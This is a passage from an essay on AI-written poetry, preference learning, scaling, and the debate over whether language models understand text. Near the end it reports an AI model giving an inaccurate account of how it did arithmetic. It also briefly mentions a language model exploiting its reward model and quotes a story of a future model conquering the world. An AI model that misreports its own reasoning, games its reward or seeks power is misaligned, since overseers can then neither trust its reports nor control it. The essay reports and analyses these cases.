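The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT separately on the complete works of each of 30 authors, much as Gwern had fine-tuned GPT-2 on old verse. The experts, who had previously preferred the human writing, now chose the AI's about 74% of the time for style and 58% for quality. General readers chose it 80% of the time for style and 70% for quality. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute part of the change to the loss of telltale features of AI writing, especially clichés. A leading AI detector flagged 97% of the earlier AI excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

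The experts also agreed with one another far more than the general readers did. This suggests that they were applying a common standard, though similar training could also have given them similar tastes. Their verdict is the best evidence here that machine writing can be good as well as popular, but it concerns short prose imitations of existing authors, and a convincing imitation need not be original.

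So far, people have mostly made predictions about whether a machine can write a great poem. The Common Reader's *How long until AI writes a great poem?* describes a podcast in which the economist Tyler Cowen said that AI would match a median poem by Pablo Neruda within a year and might reach 8.8 out of 10 within a few years, but perhaps never 10. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, expected it to reach 10 but thought that Cowen wouldn't care, because people care who made a work of art.

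Discussing greatness in January 2026, the scholar Hollis Robbins argued that language models do not yet have culture. New Savanna's *Poetry in humans and machines* (2026) gives a different reason for doubt, arguing that a language model has only a fraction of a poet's capacity because it simulates at most the neocortex, which has only 19% of the brain's neurons. This is a poor argument because we can't judge a poem from a count of neurons.

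### Teaching a model what people like

A reader called Kindly thought the samples showed that GPT-2 could learn from other people's poems, as human poets do, but could not recognise its own good lines and write more like them. Kindly argued for automating the reading of poetry rather than the writing. A program that could judge verse could train on the best of its own output and surpass human poets, as AlphaGo Zero had surpassed human players of the board game Go by playing against itself. Training GPT-2 on everything it wrote would not work, because it would learn its own faults, including the repetition.

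Gwern agreed, and said he had long thought that the answer was preference learning. He meant the form that Paul Christiano and colleagues had introduced in 2017 using simple video games. It relies on people being able to recognise a good poem even if they can't write one. vV_Vv doubted that any method that involved people during training was feasible, because neural networks need so many examples. After Gwern urged him to read the paper, vV_Vv found it interesting but wondered whether the method would work outside games.

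The method gets around the shortage of human judgements by training a second network to imitate the judges. First, the language model generates pairs of texts, and people choose the better one in each pair. The second network, called a reward model, then learns to give each text a score, r, that predicts those choices. A common formula for the probability that people prefer text A to text B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

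If two texts have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that to 73%. Once the reward model predicts people's choices reasonably well, it can score millions of new texts without further human work. The language model then trains by trial and error, and each update makes high-scoring texts more likely. Because the score covers a whole text, it can in principle penalise a poem that wanders or gets stuck, which next-token prediction does not do directly. Training may also lead the language model to produce bad texts that score well, so people judge new samples and the process repeats.

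In September 2019 OpenAI released code for applying this method to GPT-2 and reported experiments in which it trained the 774-million-parameter model to continue stories in a cheerful or physically descriptive way, and to summarise articles. Some tasks took up to 60,000 human judgements. vV_Vv had been right that the method would need a lot of human work, but a company could manage that much.

Preference learning was harder for one person to do. In *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* (2019), Gwern describes trying it on poems and folk tunes. He had used book numbers to steer the style of GPT-2's verse, but he doubted that a label such as "5 stars" could steer its quality, which seemed too subtle. Between November 2019 and January 2020 he made about 7,400 judgements over 23 rounds of training. The results seemed less repetitive, and better for music than for poetry. But in a blind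 comparison he preferred the tuned samples in only 93 of 210 cases, which is no better than chance. He suspected that he had too few judgements, and found that the language model could easily exploit the reward model. He also lost time because OpenAI's code automatically penalised any text without a full stop near the beginning. Tunes in the notation he used rarely contain one, so every tune got the same bad score.

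Companies with more money and more judges made preference learning a standard part of building chatbots. Gwern's *‘preference learning’ directory* lists work on its use in Anthropic's Claude and work on Kimi K2, a Chinese model. By then Gwern had come to blame the method for ruining AI poetry.

### Rhyme without surprise

Gwern tells this story in *‘The Fourth Truth Of Pain’ Graveyard*, a collection of abandoned drafts. In 2022 he asked models to continue William Empson's poem "This Last Pain" after its second stanza. The early GPT-3 model rhymed unreliably, invented books and dates, and sometimes produced something startling. One draft, which it attributed to Mallarmé, includes the words "this book is written in blood". A preference-tuned version of GPT-3 and then ChatGPT followed later that year. Gwern was at first pleased that they could rhyme, but then realised that they could do little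 else and that their verse had become as bland and sentimental as a greetings card. One of their drafts concludes that a "gentle, loving mind" can soften the pain.

He came to call this mode collapse, meaning that a model's output narrows to a few safe patterns. The eight ChatGPT drafts support his point about sameness. All of them start again from Empson's first line instead of continuing from where he stopped, and all reuse his image of a housemaid at a keyhole. They support his point about rhyme less well, since one of them hardly rhymes. The models also differed in more than their preference training, so the drafts can't show how much of the change that training caused.

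There is still good reason to expect preference learning to reduce variety. Suppose people prefer a hopeful ending to a bleak one 60% of the time. A model that only predicts text will write both, in roughly the proportions of its corpus, but one trained purely to maximise the score does best by always writing the hopeful ending. The judges' taste matters too. Porter and Machery's readers, few of whom read much poetry, preferred ChatGPT's plain, rhyming verse to the work of famous poets. If people like them do the judging, the training may produce what they prefer and still result in the verse that Gwern disliked.

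Gwern thinks machine poetry recovered only in late 2024 and 2025. He mainly credits models that reason at length before answering, which gives them room to revise, and the leading companies' efforts to correct mode collapse. In late 2025 he returned to the Empson project. He asked each model to suggest ten different ways to continue the poem, critique each one and give it a star rating, then write out the best and revise it line by line at least twice. He pooled results from Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 Pro and Claude 4.5, and used Kimi to help choose among them. Models were now doing much of the judging that Kindly had said GPT-2 could not do. The winning idea came from Gemini, and Gwern published the result as "The Fourth Truth Of Pain".

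The *‘GPT poetry’ directory* lists several other poems Gwern made with models in 2025, including "Silver Bird Above San Francisco" and "Parliament of Rag & Bone", and the *‘poetry by AI’ directory* adds "Apollonian 1". He wrote *Craneyard* in April 2026 to demonstrate his current method. Its closing lines address a port's cranes as dinosaurs wading through fog, and trace how bone became steel ("Dead bone to oil, oil into fire, fire to steel") and then returned to the shape of bone. In the poem, the cranes are also the port's last employees, and nobody has told them they are fired. These lines pass the test Ilforte set in 2019, because a reader can follow one thought from the bones to the redundant machines.

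Poems such as "Silver Bird" still needed a starting point from Gwern. In a comment under Robbins's essay, he said that models can invent details, select and revise quite effectively once he supplies an initial image, but that he had found no prompt that made real progress towards inventing the image itself.

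## Whether predicting words amounts to understanding, and what scale would change

The argument over what GPT-2 understood began before Gwern's poems. In *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?*, which appeared the week after OpenAI announced the model, Alexander argued that "modeling language necessarily involves modeling the world." His main evidence was a sample story that GPT-2 wrote from a one-sentence prompt about Legolas and Gimli, an elf and a dwarf from *The Lord of the Rings*, charging at some orcs. GPT-2 added Aragorn, Gandalf and a magic ring, and gave the heroes speeches about never forgetting the day. Alexander found the big picture beautiful but the details a mess. The number of rings keeps changing, and someone declares this the last battle in Middle-earth, but this has no effect on the story.

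GPT-2's writing read like a dream to Alexander, and he drew on a theory of the brain to explain why. On this theory, the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next and corrects itself when it is wrong. During sleep it keeps predicting without the correction, much as GPT-2 continues a prompt with nothing to check its predictions against. Alexander admitted that this didn't fully explain dreams, since no sensible predictor would expect Aragorn to turn out to be his maths teacher. He suggested that perhaps any weak prediction machine sounds like this, whether it is a small network or a brain running at 5% of capacity. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson commented under the post that the samples kept to the subject far better than his own dreams did. They reminded him more of a student who knows the expected opinions and is filling the page.

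A system trained to predict text learns what people say, which is usually, but not always, a good guide to the facts. One of Alexander's examples shows this limit. He observed that people automatically complete the line "Luke, I am your ___". A reader called JASSCC replied that the blank belongs at the start of the line, because Darth Vader says "No" there in the film, not "Luke". People complete the misquotation because they have heard it more often than the original.

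A machine-learning researcher then wrote to Alexander that GPT-2 was still a brute-force pattern matcher that blended up the internet. Alexander answered in *GPT-2 as step toward general intelligence* that people blend their experience too, only more finely. He imagined a series of plagiarists. The first copies "The mitochondria is the powerhouse of the cell", the next changes "powerhouse" to "energy dynamo", and a third also rearranges the sentence. The most careful one keeps only the idea, which nobody calls plagiarism. He argued that minor fantasy novelists blend Tolkien's work into imitations of it, while Tolkien blended history, literature and human experience into a new genre. He noted that GPT-2 had already picked up skills that nobody taught it, such as counting from one to five and matching a phrase to its acronym, and he thought reasoning could be another.

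The plagiarist example illustrates the view but does little to support it. The last plagiarist grasps the concept, but the researcher doubted that more blending of text would ever take a machine from rewording a concept to grasping it.

Alexander's boldest example was a proof that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have answers a computer can check quickly but cannot find quickly. He imagined a model with almost unlimited data and computing power that had become very good at predicting the next step of any proof. The simplest such model would probably share the structure of mathematics, so it could start from "P ≠ NP" and predict its way to a proof. But people have written many papers claiming to prove P ≠ NP, and all have failed so far, so a perfect predictor of human writing might well continue the prompt with another failed proof. The problem is still open, though language models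 have since proved other results that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. Those models had further training that rewarded correct answers, which partly removes the difficulty of imitating failed proofs.

### Stringing words together

Under the poetry post on Slate Star Codex, bernie638 asked whether a model trained on chemistry papers might come up with new ideas if someone asked it a thousand times for the most efficient rocket fuel. Another reader, axolotl, posted an answer in which the best fuel depends on rockets taking off from the ground and not from the sea. HeelBearCub thought this answer showed the basic problem, which was that GPT-2 had learned how words tend to go together but nothing about the concepts behind them, so it could produce new strings of words but not new ideas. HeelBearCub considered Koko the gorilla's signing closer to human language than GPT-2's output.

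Doctor Mist accepted the description but said that the rhyme and metre, which had been a surprise, made it easier to believe that people form ideas through a similar process at a higher level, using their knowledge of how ideas tend to go together. Doctor Mist did not know whether that was one level up or a hundred. HeelBearCub replied that a machine could no doubt assemble a plot from stock parts, as the Hardy Boys mysteries do, but could not distinguish a novel idea from nonsense. Doctor Mist answered that people who string ideas together don't reliably produce anything novel or profound either.

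Gwern later prompted his model with Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", and a reader called ec429 noticed that the continuations kept killing invented creatures whose names begin with J, among them the Jatmas, the Jugglern and the jahabi. Gwern suspected that the model had registered the Jabberwock as a unique name but could not reproduce the whole word, or that random sampling had spoiled it after the first letters. Either way, the continuations preserved the creature's role in the story but not its name. That is only a little more than HeelBearCub allowed, because Carroll's poem contains the words "slain the" followed by a J.

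A Reddit user called nullshun used the Tolkien story to criticize GPT-2. nullshun argued that people first picture what happens and then put it into words, so knowledge of how things work can't just be added to a text generator. In the story, Gimli tells someone "You are in good hands, dwarf", although Gimli is the dwarf. When another user suggested that he might be talking to a second dwarf, nullshun pointed out more contradictions. The enemy is finished almost at once, yet the battle lasts for hours. Gimli is among the first to charge, but later he has taken no part in the fighting. nullshun's explanation was that GPT-2 had learned that "dwarf" often ends a line of dialogue in texts about Legolas and Gimli, but not that Legolas is the one who says it.

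CantankerousV agreed about the faults but compared GPT-2 with its predecessors, which usually became incoherent within a sentence or two. If asked a year earlier how machines would get better at stories, CantankerousV would have bet on complicated systems that keep a separate record of each character, not on "just run a language model on half the internet". nullshun was describing what GPT-2 lacked, while CantankerousV was describing how much of the gap a simple method had already closed.

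### Marcus's tests

In January 2020, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the fullest early case against GPT-2 in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient. Marcus is a nativist, meaning he thinks minds start with built-in machinery for things like grammar, objects, space and time. GPT-2 had almost no such machinery, so he treated it as a test of the opposite view, often traced to John Locke, that intelligence comes almost entirely from experience. He praised the model's fluency, its tolerance of typing errors and its ability to stick to a topic, then gave it descriptions of simple situations to continue.

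In one prompt, someone puts two trophies on a table and adds another, and GPT-2 gave the total as five. In another, someone puts one cookie on each of four plates, and it gave the total as 24. Given the premises that A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C, it produced the conclusion that A is bigger than B, which only repeats the first premise. Its accuracy was about 20.6% on a pilot benchmark that Marcus presented in December 2019.

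Marcus also tried sentences about where people grew up. GPT-2 gave Greek for Athens, Italian for Rome and Portuguese for Rio de Janeiro. Marcus thought it did worse with smaller or less prominent places, giving Creole for Mykonos, Spanish for Cleveland and Trenton, and English for Hamburg. Only the answer for Mykonos is clearly a mistake. Hardly anyone from Cleveland would write that they speak fluent English, so "I speak fluent Spanish" is a good guess. The trophy example is better evidence because only one number makes sense. Marcus also found that the answers changed wildly between trials. Random sampling causes some variation, but a model that had kept track of the trophies would give "three" nearly all the probability.

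Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had told The New Yorker (2019) that a machine able to predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. Marcus answered that comprehension is a matter of interpreting what has happened, and that prediction is only one part of it. For example, Shakespeare's audience probably did not expect him to compare someone to a summer's day, but they understood him when he did.

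That example shows that people can understand a sentence without having predicted it. The sonnet doesn't refute Sutskever's claim that perfect prediction implies understanding. Marcus's trophy example even lends the claim some support, since the only dependable way to predict the number of trophies is to keep count. But GPT-2 was far from a perfect predictor. It could get most words right without keeping track of anything, which is why Marcus could call it fluent and still say that it had no idea what it was talking about.

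A commenter called jp wrote under Alexander's first post that a person can work out how many legs a dog has by picturing one and counting, whereas GPT-2 has never seen a dog. Some people later made the related argument that it was unfair to expect a system to understand the world from text alone. Marcus called this excuse absurd and cited the six-word story "For sale: baby shoes, never worn", which moves readers without any pictures. But those readers have already seen babies and shoes, so the story can't show what text could teach someone who hadn't.

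The blogger nostalgebraist thought Marcus was missing what GPT-2 revealed about language. In a 2001 book, Marcus had argued that the neural networks that best imitated human grammar were manipulating symbols, sometimes without their designers realising it. By 2019 he was complaining that deep learning had no direct way to build the meaning of a sentence from its parts. nostalgebraist replied that, by Marcus's own earlier argument, it should matter only whether a network does this, not how directly.

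GPT-2 wrote long, well-formed sentences in many styles. Either it was somehow combining parts according to rules, or a machine can do much of what linguists thought essential to language without this ability, which they thought was necessary. nostalgebraist considered either result a major discovery, but conceded that GPT-2 knew nothing and had given mixed results on the wug test, which asks children for the plural of a made-up noun. About a year later, nostalgebraist withdrew part of the essay, having come to suspect that GPT-2's design wasn't especially suited to language and simply made good use of large amounts of computing power. That weakens the hope of learning about the brain from GPT-2, but one of the two possibilities must still be true.

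### What a larger model might learn

Alexander's first post suggested a further argument, that if GPT-2 was a weak version of the right thing, a bigger version might be enough. Radford and colleagues had already found some evidence for this when they tested all four sizes of GPT-2. One test asks for the last word of a passage, which people can guess if they have read the whole passage but not from the final sentence alone. From smallest to largest, the models scored 46%, 55%, 60% and 63%, so each increase in size helped, but by less than the one before. The largest model answered only 4.1% of factual questions correctly, but the smallest answered less than 1%.

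The poetry experiment supports the narrower point that a model's failure may come from its training data rather than its design, since training on more verse fixed the lack of metre without any change to the network. It doesn't show the effect of size, because all the poems in the post came from one model. In Gwern and Presser's later comparisons, the effect of size is hard to separate from changes in data and training time.

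In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI gave the effect of size a formula. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, they found that if a model has enough data and training, its loss L depends on its number of parameters N roughly as

L(N) ≈ (c / N)^0.076

where c is a constant. Ten times the parameters cut the loss by about 16%. GPT-3, which OpenAI released later that year, had about 116 times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2, for which the formula predicts a reduction of about 30%.

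This formula estimates how well a larger model will predict, but not what it will be able to do. Gwern tried to connect the two in a 2020 essay, *The Scaling Hypothesis*. A model first learns what improves its predictions in every sentence, such as spelling, common words and grammar. After that, it can improve only by learning things that help less often, including facts, logic and what each character knows. The Tolkien story shows why such gains look small. Choosing correctly between "Legolas" and "Gimli" after the line about the dwarf affects only a few tokens in a story of several hundred, so a model that always got it right would have only a slightly lower loss. If Gwern is right, the last small improvements in prediction require something like understanding. The formula doesn't guarantee that a model will make them, because it describes an average over all kinds of text.

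GPT-3 did not persuade Marcus. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote in the subtitle of their article *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020) that the model "has no idea what it's talking about".

### The exchange of 2022

Two years later Alexander pointed out that newer models had fixed most of the failures on Marcus's earlier lists. Marcus replied that larger models had only seen more word sequences and still had no model of the world. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find plenty of failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting access. Alexander declined in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he expected Marcus and Davis to win. He disputed that failures in one model showed that its successors would fail too.

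Alexander imagined that GPT-2 could solve 20% of all the reasoning problems one might set a person, and GPT-3 could solve 40%. He asked why progress should stop short of 100%, since Marcus agreed that each model was better than the last and could name no kind of problem that would defeat them all. Alexander also compared the models with the brain, to which he assigned 100 trillion parameters while calling the figure irresponsible. On that count, GPT-2 was 100,000 times too small and GPT-3 only 1,000 times. The comparison is weak because nobody knows how to convert brain cells into parameters, but his main point doesn't depend on it. Still, two improving but imperfect scores aren't enough to establish whether a third will be perfect.

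He also doubted that people are born with a separate ability to model the world. He gave a five-year-old the questions Marcus had asked GPT-3, and she got 73% right, while the model got 63%. He cited *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* on the mistakes distracted adults make. He also quoted the psychologist Alexander Luria's interviews with Uzbek peasants. Luria told them that bears are white wherever there is always snow, and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya. When Luria asked what colour the bears there were, one man said that he had seen only black bears and did not talk about what he had not seen.

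Alexander took such answers as a sign that logic develops late and is built out of simpler pattern-matching. The peasant is a poor example of this, because he added that he might believe an old man who had been there and seen a white bear. He was reasoning carefully about whose word to trust, which GPT-2 never did. Alexander put the chance that his theory of the mind was right at close to 50%.

He was more confident about what the machines would do. He gave a 66% chance that by 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, for example by doing better than a ten-year-old. Current models routinely answer questions like the ones about trophies and cookies, though they still get some things wrong that people find easy. He gave a 90% chance that the first system most people accept as generally intelligent would descend from the methods behind GPT-3, and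 a 66% chance that it would also lack the built-in symbolic machinery that Marcus recommends. These two predictions will be harder to judge. Today's systems are still large neural networks, but they often write and run ordinary programs to do their calculations, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as adding symbols.

### How the readers' predictions turned out

NLeseul proposed testing whether the model could write C programs of some length that compile, because the result wouldn't depend on a charitable reading. A compiler rejects a program that uses a variable before declaring it, so the model would have to remember what it had declared, just as it needed to remember that Gimli was a dwarf. If it succeeded, NLeseul might get "vaguely excited" about the idea that statistics can yield knowledge. Models passed this test long ago. They now write programs of many thousands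 of lines, run the compiler and use its error messages to correct their work.

nullshun's prediction fared worse. It was that a language model would finish learning to count, by working out how written numbers work, long before it could tell a passable story, because a story needs a far more complex model of people and places. GPT-2 did find counting hard. When summerstay used it to continue a numbered list by Borges, the numbers ran from 14 to 17, went back to 14 and 15, and then jumped to 21. But stories came first. OpenAI reported that GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly, but got only about 80% of three-digit sums right and 9% of five-digit ones. ChatGPT could write a dull but coherent story in 2022 while still getting long multiplications wrong. nullshun had compared how complicated the two tasks are and overlooked how exact they have to be. One wrong digit ruins a sum,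 whereas a story can survive several slips.

These outcomes show that the faults HeelBearCub and nullshun correctly identified in GPT-2 were not permanent features of language models. They are weaker evidence that prediction alone was enough, because companies also train current models on human preferences and on problems with checkable answers. They also do not show whether the models understand what they write. Alexander made a related point in 2022, that a model could do great harm whether or not it was truly intelligent. In his story, a future GPT conquers the world by imitating Caesar and Alexander the Great, and alien archaeologists later conclude that it never showed any true intelligence.

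A reader called Rachael wanted an AI that could explain why it had chosen a word or departed from the metre, and thought one would soon be able to fake this convincingly. Another commenter, axolotl, replied that even a much better GPT would write the poem, look at it, and guess why someone might have written it that way. It might say, for example, that a line about lilies referred to its late sister Lily. It would do this, axolotl argued, because its makers had designed it to produce text that a person would write rather than text that was true.

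Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the study that found Claude 3.5 Haiku planning its rhymes, describes a close parallel in arithmetic. When the model adds 36 and 59, one set of components estimates the rough size of the answer, around 92, and another determines that the last digit is 5 because the numbers end in 6 and 9. Together these give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model gave the schoolbook explanation that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers did not see that method in the model's internal workings. One calculation by one model can't show that every such explanation is invented, but this explanation was much as axolotl had predicted.

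The result also helps with a disagreement among commenters on *Does GPT-2 Understand Anything?*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Some were willing to say a model understands a text if its internal state captures what the text is about and helps it predict what follows. One commenter also required the model to know why it holds a belief and be able to use that knowledge. For addition, Claude 3.5 Haiku met the first standard, since its method gave the right answer, but failed the second, since it could not report that method. People often fail the second standard too. As niohiki remarked in reply to Rachael, they are not particularly good at knowing why they do things, and few poets could say exactly how a rhyme came to them.
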